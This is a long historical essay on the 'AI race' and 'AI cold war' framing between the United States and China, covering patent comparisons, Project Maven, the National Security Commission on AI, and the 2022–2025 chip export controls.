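Joanna Bryson, a professor of AI ethics in Berlin, and Helena Malikova, an economist at the European Commission, doubted that the world had only two AI powers. Policymakers in Europe were hearing that regulation would hand victory to China and that Europe's only real option was to side with the United States. One witness told a Council of Europe committee in September 2020 that Europe was philosophising about ethics during a third world war fought with technology. Bryson and Malikova also traced a chart shown to Dutch ambassadors that grouped all of Asia's large technology companies under the label "China".

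Bryson and Malikova compared the United States, China, the European Economic Area and the rest of the world, using every company that had registered at least two patents in 2019 in the main AI category of the World Intellectual Property Organization, a United Nations agency. For each region, they added up the companies' patents and their stock market value in September 2020. Europe roughly equalled China in patents. The rest of the world exceeded China and Europe combined on both measures, and the United States exceeded all the others together.

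He and Heeks give the market values as $9.8 billion for the United States and $1.5 billion for China. These figures are evidently mistakes. Bryson and Malikova counted in thousands of euros, so the totals should be about €9.8 trillion and €1.5 trillion.

Both measures have limits. Stock market value covers everything a company sells, not just AI, and omits unlisted firms such as China's Huawei, one of the largest patent holders in the sample. Patent results depend heavily on where the patents are counted. Allison and Schmidt had China filing 2.5 times as many AI patents as the United States in 2018, while Bryson and Malikova found it far behind a year later. Both can be right, because Chinese applicants filed mostly at home, as they still do. Inventors in China published more than 43,000 groups of patents on generative AI in 2024 and 2025, according to WIPO (2026), but WIPO's *Accelerating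 GenAI patenting activity* found that only about 9 percent of such groups worldwide were international in 2025. A company that pays to protect an invention abroad probably expects to sell it there, so the international count is the better guide to commercial strength, while the domestic count mainly shows how much activity there is.

Bryson and Malikova acknowledged that they had not disproved a new cold war, and that their data did not include countries known for cyberattacks. They suspected that some people who used the phrase wanted to block new European rules for technology companies. Malikova had a stake in the issue too, because she worked in the department that enforces competition law against those companies. Their picture of a world with several AI powers fits large technology companies better than it fits frontier models, where the United States and China now lead.

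### Whether the words do harm

Other critics cared less about who was ahead than about what race language might cause. In *An AI race for strategic advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) considered the dangers of both the narrative and an actual race. A laboratory that believes a rival is close behind has a reason to cut short its safety tests, even if the belief is wrong. A government with the same belief may prepare for conflict, and the other side will see it preparing. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, both at Cambridge, wanted their colleagues to describe AI in ways that encouraged cooperation. They based their argument on incentives and did not measure the effects race language had already had. Their paper, written in November 2017, shared the best paper award at a new conference on AI and ethics.

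Several critics thought the metaphor did not fit the technology. Defense One (2018) objected that AI is not a weapon, a point Diehl and Lambach repeated in 2022. CNAS's *The Algorithms of August* (2018), by contrast, predicted many arms races, in which numerous countries and some armed groups would compete to develop different algorithms. Nextgov's *Don't Call It an 'Arms Race'* (2019) described how closely the two countries worked together. Chinese and American researchers wrote papers jointly, and the Chinese search company Baidu belonged to a US-based consortium on safe AI. Pascal and Hwang proposed a mixture of competition and cooperation.

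Allison and Schmidt replied, in effect, that competition brings out the best in people, as marathon runners go faster in company. But they also wanted Washington to explore limits on AI with Beijing, and they admitted they could find no equivalent of mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stalemate that had made the US–Soviet arms race somewhat stable. They and their critics therefore agreed that an unlimited race would be dangerous, but disagreed about whether Americans in 2020 needed urgency or restraint more. The answer depends a good deal on whether one trusts Ding's measurements or Allison and Schmidt's.

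### A review of 62 publications

By 2024 the phrase "AI cold war" had its own scholarly literature. The researchers He and Heeks searched Google Scholar and Web of Science for the phrase and kept 62 publications, after discarding work on other subjects or other pairs of countries. They added policy documents from government agencies, commissions and think tanks, choosing them by importance because there were too many to search systematically. They grouped the arguments by theme and assessed them.

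Writers who accept the term "AI Cold War" mostly justify it by presenting AI as a security matter (securitisation). They argue that nearly all AI has both military and civilian uses, that software is harder to contain than missiles, and that the US and Chinese militaries are both investing heavily. Some also cite the contest between democracy and autocracy. Chinese officials reject the term and accuse Washington of a "cold war mentality". But Zeng, one of the scholars in the review, argues that Beijing also presents AI as a security matter, to mobilise local governments and companies.

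Critics in the review say that the term exaggerates Chinese strength, as American officials once exaggerated the number of Soviet bombers and missiles. They say it helps technology companies and defence contractors win public money and avoid regulation, though some accept that the people who use it are sincere. They also blame it for damage to joint research and for suspicion of Chinese-American scientists, some of whom the US government investigated under its "China Initiative". This effect is hard to prove, because Washington also had real cases of espionage to worry about and might have acted much the same without the term.

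The review explains the arguments well but is a poor guide to how many people hold them. He and Heeks do not say how many of the 62 publications fall on each side. Searching for the exact phrase "AI cold war" probably also finds too many critics, because scholars who object to the term have to use it, while officials can treat China as a rival without using it. Much of the review's evidence is about an "arms race", which He and Heeks treat as a close equivalent.

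He and Heeks found very little research on how poorer countries see the rivalry, although the two-bloc theory depends on what those countries do. Even American allies have not behaved quite as the theory predicts. Japan and South Korea have been reluctant to fully support Washington's export controls, and a South Korean presidential adviser has promoted "sovereign AI" to countries that do not want to depend on either power.

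## 2018–2021: The Pentagon, the White House and the National Security Commission on AI

While scholars and journalists argued over whether the rivalry was a cold war, American officials were writing it into government policy, cautiously at first. The Pentagon and the White House issued documents on AI a day apart in February 2019. The Pentagon's document mentioned China once, and the White House's did not mention it at all. Two years later the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a panel Congress had created in 2018, told the president and Congress that the United States had to win the AI competition with China.

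### China and Russia move up the list

The Trump administration's National Security Strategy of December 2017 called China and Russia "revisionist powers". Its National Defense Strategy of January 2018 ranked competition with them as the top security concern, above terrorism.

AI had only a small place in this. The defence strategy, as quoted in Inside Privacy's *Defense Department Releases Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, lists it with advanced computing, "big data" analytics and other technologies that the military would need for future wars. In April 2018, Hoadley and Lucas (2018) told members of Congress in *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* that military AI research was under way in fields including logistics, intelligence, cyberspace and vehicles. By then the administration had named the rivals and listed AI as a technology the military needed, but had not yet explained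 how the two were connected.

### Google and Project Maven

Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work set up Project Maven in April 2017 to bring commercial AI into military use quickly. Its software finds and tracks objects in video so that analysts don't have to watch footage for hours. Google was one of the contractors. In the spring of 2018, more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter asking the company to stay out of the business of war, and in June Google announced that it would not renew the contract when it expired the following year. It also published principles that ruled out building weapons but allowed other military work.

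The employees were objecting to a technology company's part in killing, which had little to do with China, but Google's critics brought China into the dispute. Work pointed out that Google had opened an AI research centre in Beijing in December 2017, and said that whatever it developed there could end up with the Chinese military. General Joseph Dunford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told senators in March 2019 that Google's work in China indirectly benefited the Chinese military. In July the investor Peter Thiel called the company's conduct "seemingly treasonous". Thiel had co-founded Palantir, a data company that sells to the Pentagon and later became a main contractor on Maven.

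Google answered that it did no work for the Chinese military and still did some for the American military. The critics' general worry was reasonable, since China's policy of "military-civil fusion" is meant to turn civilian research to military use, but they did not publicly identify any Google research that had reached the Chinese armed forces. Later that July, Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin said that he and Trump had looked into the matter and found nothing of concern.

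The Maven dispute still changed the argument about firms' duties. Turning down a Pentagon contract had mostly been a business or ethical decision, but now a company that did so could expect to be told it was helping China. According to Transformer, Defense Secretary Mark Esper urged technology companies in 2019 to work with the military on AI, citing China's ambitions as the reason. In NSI (2019), a collection of expert reactions to the Pentagon's AI strategy, the cybersecurity executive Bryson Bort gave the Google employees' refusal as an example of how ethical questions could slow the military down.

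### Two documents in February 2019

The Pentagon adopted a classified AI strategy in summer 2018 and published a 17-page summary on 12 February 2019. According to the Center for Public Integrity's *Pentagon spells out its rationale for embracing artificial intelligence*, officials seemed to be answering both complaints that they were careless about the risks of AI in weapons and complaints that they were too timid in the face of rival countries.

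China and Russia appear in one sentence of the summary. The Department of Defense wrote that other nations, "particularly China and Russia", were investing heavily in military AI, including in uses that raised questions about human rights. It said these investments threatened to erode American advantages and destabilise "the free and open international order". The department did not give figures for either country's spending or say who was ahead, though its warning about erosion presumably meant that the United States still had an advantage.

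Axios' *The Pentagon's alluring AI pitch to Silicon Valley* (2019) reported that the Pentagon had cast Chinese development of intelligent weapons as "an existential threat to the international order". The Pentagon's own wording was considerably weaker. It named Russia alongside China and did not call the threat existential. Axios also quoted the Pentagon's warning that failure to adopt AI in the military would lead to obsolete equipment, weaker alliances, less access to foreign markets and a lower standard of living. This warning was the Pentagon's strongest claim that delay was dangerous, but it did not mention China, and the Pentagon's summary gave no evidence for it.

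The strategy ordered fairly mundane work. The Pentagon wanted to begin with software that helps analysts read images, predicts which parts of an aircraft or armoured vehicle will fail, and takes over repetitive office work. It promised common data and cloud services, staff training, ethical principles and research on making AI less prone to accidents. Its plan for talks with foreign militaries to reduce the chance of miscalculation was closer to arms control than to racing.

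Most of this work fell to the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. According to AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, the office of the Pentagon's chief information officer established the centre in June 2018. Its staff were to run a few large projects across the armed services, help each service with smaller ones, and turn successful prototypes into tools that everyone could use. Longer-term research stayed with the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, or DARPA.

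On February 11, 2019, President Trump signed *Executive Order 13859*, which launched the "American AI Initiative". The order opens by stating that the United States is the world leader in AI research and use, and treats keeping that lead as a matter of economic and national security. It mentions strategic competitors and adversaries four times without naming any. American negotiators were in Beijing for trade talks that week, which may be one reason, though executive orders often leave countries unnamed.

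The Trump administration told agencies to treat AI as a research priority and budget an "appropriate" amount, but it set no sum. It also told them to:

- open more government data and models to researchers
- look for ways to reduce barriers to the use of AI when regulating it
- prepare a plan for technical standards within 180 days
- prefer American citizens, where the law allowed, for federal AI fellowships and training
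- draw up a plan within 120 days, secret if necessary, to protect the American advantage from competitors

The secret plan is the item most obviously aimed at China. The rest would have made sense as a growth policy even without a rival, and much of it resembles what the Obama White House recommended in 2016. But Obama's advisers wanted faster innovation mainly to raise productivity, whereas the first reason given in Trump's order is leadership.

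### Fifteen commissioners

Congress created the National Security Commission on AI (NSCAI) in the annual defence bill that Trump signed on 13 August 2018. The American Institute of Physics names Representative Elise Stefanik, a New York Republican, as the key lawmaker behind it. The law required the commission to consider how to advance AI "to comprehensively address the national security and defense needs of the United States". Its remit covered competitiveness, research, training, international cooperation, ethics and the risks of military use. Congress had therefore already decided that the country should advance AI for national security, and was asking the commission how to do it.

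Members of Congress and the secretaries of defense and commerce chose the 15 commissioners (The Washington Times, 2021). Eric Schmidt became chairman and Work vice chairman. The other members included Safra Catz, the chief executive of Oracle; Andrew Jassy, who ran Amazon's cloud business and would soon run the whole company; Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientist; and Andrew Moore, who led AI at Google's cloud business. Chris Darby and Gilman Louie had both headed In-Q-Tel, the investment fund that serves American intelligence agencies. The remaining members included a NASA scientist, a university president, a former communications regulator and Jason Matheny, who had run the intelligence agencies' research arm. No member came from a group that campaigned on civil liberties or arms control.

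The *Preface* to NSCAI's final report presents openness as one of the commission's guiding principles, citing five public meetings and more than 2,500 pages of released records. The commission did not do all of this voluntarily. The privacy group EPIC sued it for its records in 2019, and a federal judge ruled in 2020 that it had to hold open meetings.

### The interim report

The commission presented its first substantial findings on 4 November 2019. NSCAI's *Interim Report* (2019) called China "our most serious strategic competitor" and said AI would be at the centre of the competition. The report set AGI aside as too uncertain and concentrated on AI for particular tasks. It also said that AI "is not hidden in a top secret Manhattan Project", because most of the algorithms were public. Sam Altman had reportedly told intelligence officials roughly the opposite about China two years earlier.

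The commissioners gave evidence on both sides. China's total spending on research had risen thirtyfold between 1991 and 2015, from a very low base, and looked likely to pass American spending within a decade. Chinese firms were close to leading in some commercial uses of AI. But about 80 percent of the foreigners who earned computer science doctorates in the United States stayed there, and American companies made up three-quarters of the world's 100 most promising AI start-ups. The commissioners also doubted Kai-Fu Lee's argument about data, because they thought records of Chinese shoppers mainly help a company understand Chinese shoppers.

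Schmidt had warned in 2017 that Beijing planned to be ahead by 2025, but he was fairly relaxed at the launch. According to FedScoop's *China's lead on some aspects of AI doesn't mean it's ahead 'overall'*, he said that China led in facial recognition and financial technology, while the most original research still came from the West. Work added that the commission had tried "not to have a scorecard". Nine months later, in his essay with Graham Allison, Schmidt was far more alarmed, although the evidence had changed much less than his tone.

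The interim report described what it called entanglement between the American and Chinese AI sectors. American universities had trained many of China's best AI researchers, American laboratories employed Chinese scientists, and investors in each country owned parts of companies in the other. The commissioners took Chinese espionage seriously, citing the Justice Department's finding that over 90 percent of its cases of state economic espionage from 2011 to 2018 involved China. But they passed on a warning from American companies and universities that withholding hardware and know-how could speed up China's own development. They wanted any restrictions to be narrow and tied to specific threats.

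NSCAI had already taken a side in the argument over Maven. It reported that some technology workers wanted their employers to avoid the Pentagon, and then asked companies to accept a "shared sense of responsibility" for national security. It also worried that debate would "paralyze AI development", and argued that inaction raised as many ethical problems as action. Elsewhere in the report, it warned that some countries might field AI before it was safe, but it did not say how the United States could hurry without running the same risk.

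Early reactions focused mostly on the rivalry. Fortune (2019) wrote that China's progress was "clearly on the U.S. tech world’s mind". MuckRock's *The U.S. needs to “get AI right” — and fast — says government group* listed private industry with China among those who might prosper at America's expense if the federal government did not lead. CNAS's *Artificial Intel* (2019) found "a lot to like", under a headline warning that time was not on America's side. Work had once run CNAS, so its approval is not very independent.

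### The final report

The commission published its final report of about 750 pages on 1 March 2021. In the *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work wrote that "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era." They called China "an AI peer in many areas and an AI leader in some applications", and said the United States "must win" the part of the AI competition that was sharpening its rivalry with China. They wanted countries to "race together" on research such as the search for vaccines.

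NSCAI's *Final Report* contained the race narrative's four main claims. It said that China wanted AI leadership and was organised to get it. It said that the United States was still ahead, but that China could pass it within ten years "if current trends do not change". It also said that advances in AI "build on themselves and confer significant first-mover advantages", and it treated delay as dangerous enough to give the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies until 2025 to become "AI-ready".

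Much of the argument depends on the claim about first-mover advantages, which the commissioners barely defended in their summary. The claim also fits badly with their statement that AI was "often open-source, and diffusing rapidly", which should help whoever comes second. They seem to have known that the usual comparisons were weak, since the summary opens by rejecting several of them, including the space race.

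Schmidt and Work also called the contest "a values competition" and described Chinese surveillance as a chilling precedent, much as writers on the AI Cold War had. The interim report had noted that at least 74 other countries used AI for surveillance, many of them liberal democracies. The commissioners had reserved judgement on autonomous weapons in 2019, but now opposed a global ban, calling it neither feasible nor in America's interest. They wanted the United States to state publicly that only people may authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same promise from China and Russia.

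NSCAI wanted federal spending on non-military AI research to double every year, from about $1 billion in 2021 to $32 billion in 2026. AIP reported a further target of $8 billion a year for the Pentagon's AI research by 2025. Schmidt and Work called $40 billion for research a "modest down payment" and noted that Eisenhower's interstate highways had cost the equivalent of $96 billion.

In 2019, the commission had found that the National Science Foundation, the main source of federal money for academic computer science, would have to double its budget for basic AI research just to fund the very best proposals it received. The later target of a thirtyfold increase was also meant to pay for shared computing and new institutes, but it looks more like an attempt to convey urgency than an estimate of what researchers could use.

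### A two-generation lead in chips

The commissioners had a stronger case on hardware. The United States no longer made the most advanced chips, and most of them came from a single plant in Taiwan, 110 miles across the water from mainland China. The commission proposed spending about $35 billion to rebuild American chip manufacturing and wanted the country to stay "at least two generations ahead of China". A new generation of chips has tended to arrive every two or three years, so this meant a lead of roughly four to six years.

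The commission wanted to keep such a lead by building better factories at home and slowing China down. It was much less cautious about slowing China down than it had been in 2019. NSCAI's chapter summary, *Technology Protection*, says export controls should also hold back competitors' efforts to develop their own industries. It estimates the annual cost of Chinese technology theft at $300 billion to $600 billion, a very wide range taken from an official quoted in a newspaper.

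The commission's most specific proposal concerned lithography machines, which use light to print circuits on silicon. The most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines. Argon fluoride (ArF) immersion machines are a generation older, but a skilled manufacturer can make quite advanced chips with them by printing each layer several times. Dutch and Japanese companies dominate this market, so the commission wanted the Netherlands and Japan to join the United States in a policy of presumptive denial, under which officials would refuse licences to export either type of machine to China unless there was a strong reason not to.

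The commission proposed much narrower controls on AI chips themselves. It wanted to restrict particular uses, to prevent American chips from aiding human rights abuses, but did not propose keeping the chips out of China altogether. The October 2022 controls went considerably further.

NSCAI warned that overly broad export controls could stifle American innovation, and that the Commerce Department lacked the technical staff to design good rules. Congress had told the department in 2018 to identify emerging technologies that needed protection, but more than two years later it had not named any under that law. In its detailed blueprint, NSCAI asked the president to adopt the guiding principle that controls "will not supplant investment and innovation".

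### What Congress and the White House adopted

The commission began sending Congress proposals in 2019, before its final report, and a subcommittee of the House Armed Services Committee (2021) held a hearing on them in September 2020. NSCAI says that Congress adopted "a number of" them in the defence act for 2021. That act moved the Joint AI Center up to report to the deputy defense secretary, much as the commission had urged. The Pentagon folded the centre into a new Chief Digital and AI Office in 2022.

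The final report had a mixed fate.

| What the commission proposed | What happened |
|---|---|
| $32 billion a year for non-military AI research by 2026, with $16 billion in 2025 | Agencies spent about $3.3 billion in 2025 |
| $8 billion a year for military AI research by 2025 | The Pentagon requested about $1.8 billion for AI for 2024 |
| About $35 billion for chip manufacturing | Congress provided $39 billion in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 |
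| A National Technology Foundation | Congress gave the National Science Foundation a technology directorate instead |
| Shared computing for researchers | The National Science Foundation launched a pilot in 2024 |
| A Technology Competitiveness Council under the vice president | No president created one |
| A Digital Service Academy and a civilian digital reserve | Congress created neither |
| A pledge of human control over nuclear weapons, with China and Russia | Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the principle in November 2024; Russia did not join them |
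| Presumptive denial of EUV and immersion machines to China | EUV machines stay out of China; many immersion machines still get in |

The figure for 2025 comes from CSIS's *Federal R&D Funding Matters for U.S. AI Leadership*, and the figure for the Pentagon's request comes from Transformer. The shortfall was predictable. When two congressional subcommittees discussed the report in March 2021, Federal Budget IQ (2021) judged that members took it seriously, but called its recommendations "aspirational" and put their total cost at more than $170 billion over several years.

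It is hard to say how much influence the commission had, even where the government adopted its recommendations. In June 2020 senators introduced a bill to subsidise chip factories, and Congress approved the programme in principle two months before the commission's final report. The commission also supported denying EUV machines to China, but the first Trump administration had already worked with the Dutch government to do this in 2019, according to CNAS (2025).

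The proposal on immersion machines was newer, and governments adopted only part of it. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future* found that country-wide controls had kept only the most advanced equipment out of China, while toolmakers kept supplying large quantities of very capable older machines. AEI's *The Lithography Loophole* credits the ban on EUV machines with depriving Chinese AI laboratories of compute, and calls for a country-wide presumption of denial to close the remaining gap. If AEI is right, the commission identified this gap well before most policymakers acted on it.

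The commission's influence through its people may have mattered as much. Matheny, who had founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, joined the Biden White House in 2021. Transformer, citing reporting by *WIRED*, traces much of the work on the 2022 chip controls to people who had overlapped at the center and at the White House science office. Schmidt later funded the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank led by the commission's former executive director, to continue the commission's work.

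### Expertise and interest

Supporters praised the commission for treating technology as a matter of national strategy. Defense One's *A Solid Plan to Compete with China in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) called the report "the opening salvo of a much-needed effort". The best argument that the commission's warning was sound rests on the state of the US government itself. The commissioners had good access to the agencies they were judging, and they found outdated computers, slow purchasing and too few people who understood software. The government could have had all of these problems without China or any other rival.

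They were also right about compute, and earlier than many others. Schmidt and Work warned that the most advanced research needed so much computing power that only a few big companies and powerful states might be able to afford it, which fairly describes how frontier models developed. Only seven months earlier, Schmidt and Allison had ranked brain power above computing power.

The first objection to the commission is its membership, which Transformer describes as "stacked with industry insiders". People from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, which all sell cloud computing, helped write a report that urged the Pentagon to build a common digital infrastructure and the government to give researchers access to cloud services. In December 2022 the Pentagon awarded the same four companies places on a cloud contract worth up to $9 billion. While chairing the commission, Schmidt still owned a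 large stake in Alphabet and invested in AI start-ups.

None of this shows that the commissioners were insincere. The four companies are the largest American cloud providers for government work and would probably have won the contract anyway, and a panel with nobody from industry would have known much less about AI. Some of the recommendations, such as better testing of AI systems and easier immigration for skilled workers, have wide support from people with no financial stake in them. But nobody on the commission had a strong reason to ask whether the United States could safely go slower. Its proposals on chip equipment also cost the members' own companies little, since the companies that would lose sales were toolmakers.

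In 2019 the commissioners called private investment "necessary but insufficient" to keep America's advantages. The government then spent about a fifth of the research funding they recommended for 2025, but private investment in American AI passed $109 billion in 2024, and American companies kept the lead in frontier models. This suggests that the commission overestimated how soon a shortage of federal money would matter. CSIS argues that public research lays the groundwork for private research decades later, in which case the harm from the shortfall would not be visible yet. Chip controls also held China back during the same years, which makes it harder to judge how much the shortfall mattered.

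## 2021–2025: Biden and "as large of a lead as possible"

In March 2021 NSCAI called for the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China in chips. On 16 September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Joe Biden's national security adviser, said the country should instead seek "as large of a lead as possible". He was speaking in Washington to the Special Competitive Studies Project, Eric Schmidt's think tank. Three weeks later, the Commerce Department cut China off from the best American AI chips.

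### A speech about chips

*Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022) deals mostly with research money, visas for scientists, clean energy and alliances. In a short passage on export controls, Sullivan said Washington had long used a "sliding scale", under which it needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors in key technologies. He thought this no longer suited the times. He gave "advanced logic and memory chips" as examples of foundational technologies in which "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible".

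Under a sliding scale, the chips China may buy improve whenever American chips do. For example, if American companies are making fifth-generation chips, they may sell China the third generation, and once they make the sixth, they may sell the fourth. Without the scale, the limit can stay fixed while American chips improve, so the gap grows with every generation.

AI was a small part of the speech. Sullivan listed it with microelectronics and quantum computing in the first of three families of important technologies. The other two were biotechnology and clean energy. He didn't mention AGI or call the contest a race. He also didn't name the competitor he described as "determined to overtake U.S. technological leadership", but he plainly meant China.

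Sullivan later gave AI a larger role in his account of the chip controls. In The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China* (2026), he said that even before ChatGPT his colleagues were convinced that AI would transform almost everything and that compute was central to leading in it. AI was already one of his main reasons for controlling chips. People tend to remember their past views as more far-sighted than they were, but the October rule supports his account, because its thresholds picked out the chips best suited to training AI models.

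A month after the speech, Sullivan described the policy as a "small yard, high fence", meaning that Washington would restrict only a few technologies, but strictly. His interviewer thought this sounded quite different from "as large of a lead as possible". The two phrases are compatible, since one is about how many technologies to protect and the other about how far ahead to stay. But nearly every industry uses chips, so restricting even a few technologies can affect much of a modern economy. According to The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), Biden told his staff to "use a scalpel" on the export controls but to "go for the jugular" in the wider technological competition.

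### The rule of 7 October 2022

Biden had approved the controls by early 2022, but talks to bring in Japan and the Netherlands were slow. Officials wanted to act before Chinese companies could buy the H100, a powerful new AI chip that the American company Nvidia was about to mass-produce. In August, China responded to House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan with missile launches and naval exercises around the island. A former official told The Wire China that this response created an "enabling environment". That month the administration privately told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H100 or the older A100 to China.

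The full rule followed on 7 October. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control office, summarised it in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022).

| What now needed a licence | Scope | Start |
|---|---|---|
| Supplies for advanced chip factories in China | factories making logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, DRAM memory at 18 nanometres or below, or flash memory with 128 or more layers | 7 October |
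| Certain chipmaking machines | mainly tools that deposit very thin films of metal on a wafer | 7 October |
| Help from Americans | work that supports advanced chip production in China | 12 October |
| AI chips, and computers containing them | chips above two thresholds, one for speed and one for connections | 21 October |
| Parts for supercomputers in China | machines of 100 petaflops or more (100 million billion precise calculations a second) in a space of 41,600 cubic feet or less | 21 October |
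| Foreign-made goods for 28 Chinese organisations | supercomputing centres, universities, chip designers and surveillance companies already on a US blacklist | 21 October |

The rule covered only chips that met both thresholds. The first was a score of at least 4,800, which officials calculated by multiplying the trillions of operations a chip could perform each second by the number of bits in each operation. A chip doing 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second scored exactly 4,800. The second threshold was a transfer rate of 600 gigabytes a second between the chip and other chips. Developers train a large model on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so slow connections waste much of the chips' speed.

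Most licence applications faced the presumption of denial that NSCAI had proposed for lithography machines. Applications to supply factories in China owned by American or allied companies were reviewed case by case. The rule also covered chips made abroad with American technology, so the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC could not simply fill the orders that Nvidia had to turn down. The restriction on people reached even further, because an American engineer could need a licence to service a foreign-made machine in an advanced Chinese factory, even without knowing what the factory's chips were for.

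### Military use, human rights or a general lead

The legal text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), gave two main reasons for the controls. Officials wrote that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, operate autonomous systems, and design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. They also wrote that it was using AI to track its citizens without regard for human rights. In support, they cited China's intent to lead the world in AI by 2030, a target the State Council had set in 2017.

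A few days later, at a briefing on 13 October, the bureau publicly gave a third reason for the controls. It said they reflected Sullivan's aim of keeping as large a lead as possible, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's advisory *US Government Expands Export Controls* (2022).

The military case was strongest for supercomputers. Four of the 28 organisations had been on the blacklist since 2015 because American officials believed their machines helped to develop nuclear explosives. For AI chips the case was more general, and the rule applied to a Chinese hospital as much as to a missile designer. Officials justified this by saying that China's policy of military-civil fusion made it impossible to tell where the chips would end up. That is reasonable, but it means that someone worried only about the Chinese army could have written the same rule as someone who wanted to hold back the whole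 Chinese AI industry.

Dean Ball, a lead writer of President Trump's 2025 AI plan, thinks the second motive was the real one. He told The Wire China that the military purpose was "a nice lie people in DC have told themselves". He believes the Chinese military will get the chips it needs whatever Washington does, and that the controls are really aimed at ordinary business and consumer uses.

Nathan Labenz put a similar objection to Sullivan in a 2025 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. He said that defenders of the controls had first talked about denying China cutting-edge military applications, then about denying it frontier models, and most recently about ensuring that the United States could run ten times as many AI workers. He asked whether Washington was now trying to deny Chinese people their AI doctors.

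Sullivan said it was not. He argued that very capable AI is itself a source of military and intelligence advantage, so a country should not sell a serious rival the chips needed to build it. Ball is probably right that most present-day military uses need fairly few chips. Sullivan's argument depends instead on frontier models becoming powerful enough to affect the balance of power between states.

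### The officials behind the controls

The Trump administration had supplied the legal method in 2020, when it used an obscure provision to stop foreign factories from using American technology to make chips for the Chinese company Huawei. "We realized we had a chokepoint in the semiconductor supply chain," Chris McGuire, then a research leader at NSCAI, told The Wire China. At Jason Matheny's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Saif Khan, Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan had helped write reports urging the United States and its allies to tighten control over chips and the machines that make them.

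All five had joined the Biden administration by 2021, some at the National Security Council and others at the White House science office. According to Transformer's summary of an account in *WIRED*, Matheny, Chhabra and Buchanan did the key work. Several former officials told The Wire China that Chhabra was a key architect who brought the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State together. Chhabra seems to have regarded the advantage as temporary. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, he said the question was how long the United States and its allies could keep it before China learned to make the technology itself.

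Critics have examined who funded this work. CSET received money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation backed by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and concerned with global catastrophes. According to Transformer, which the same foundation funds, Open Philanthropy once gave OpenAI $30 million and has close links with OpenAI's rival Anthropic. In 2024 Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, complained that agencies were hiring AI staff through a scheme that let outside interests shape policy, and that large AI companies were in effect influencing the administration from within. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*, which reported his complaint, cautioned that Buchanan's and Matheny's ties to CSET do not prove that the think tank or its donors dictated their opinions.

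The caution seems right. These officials had published their proposals before they took office, so their likely actions were public knowledge. The technology industry also didn't have a single interest. Nvidia fought the controls, and China's share of its revenue fell from 21 percent in 2022 to 13 percent in 2024, although its sales there nearly tripled.

### Closing gaps, then the whole world

The October 2022 rule covered only chips that exceeded both thresholds, so Nvidia soon made versions with slower connections that kept most of their speed, and sold them in China as the A800 and H800. Commerce banned both in October 2023, in what officials called a clean-up rule, and extended the controls to the overseas operations of companies based in China.

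The tightening followed months of argument. According to The Wire China, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo's department proposed letting Nvidia sell a chip "basically equivalent" to the A800, and the White House and three other departments refused. Raimondo supported other parts of the tightening and pressed the Dutch and Japanese governments hard to match American rules. But in December 2024 she said that "trying to hold China back is a fool's errand", which is hard to reconcile with seeking the largest possible lead.

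Officials had also misjudged what Chinese factories could do with the machines they already had. In September 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor, well beyond the rule's 14-nanometre limit. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* explains that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC had made the processor by using repeated exposures on older lithography machines, the kind NSCAI had wanted to keep out of China. In December 2024 Commerce further restricted China's access to high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips, and to chipmaking equipment produced anywhere in the world. The restrictions included exemptions for Japan and the Netherlands.

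The last rule, in January 2025, went far beyond China. Officials feared that Chinese companies were getting chips through countries such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, so they wrote a system for controlling AI chip sales worldwide. Close allies could buy fairly freely, most other countries faced limits, and China and other adversaries remained shut out. The rule also covered the weights of the most advanced closed models. (Transformer dates controls on model weights to October 2022, but the rule of that month covered only hardware and the software and know-how for making it.)

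Diversion of chips to China was the most urgent reason for the January rule, though not the only one. Sullivan told The Cognitive Revolution that he wanted the world to run on American AI and supported selling chips to the Gulf states under strict security. But he also wanted most computing capacity, and all leading-edge training, to stay in the United States, so that Americans would not depend on the Middle East for compute as they once had for oil. A worldwide limit on chip exports helps with that whether or not chips are diverted to China.

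Nvidia called the rule a "200+ page regulatory morass". Michael Horowitz, a Defense Department official who worked on it, described the dilemma more fairly. If the United States sells more chips abroad, more will probably leak to China, but if it sells fewer, Chinese companies may fill the gap. Trump's Commerce Department rescinded the rule in May 2025, and later that year Trump began to loosen the controls on sales to China itself.

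### AGI enters the reasoning

Biden's officials and some of their critics disagree about how much ChatGPT changed the administration's thinking. Buchanan, by then a White House adviser on AI, said in a December 2024 discussion published by The Cipher Brief that the administration had been working on AI before ChatGPT and that its policies were consistent. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes a shift from general worries about AI misuse to a fear that China would reach AGI first and gain "unspecified advantages". Transformer reports that three ideas spread in policy circles after ChatGPT: AGI was close, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever had it first would gain a decisive strategic advantage.

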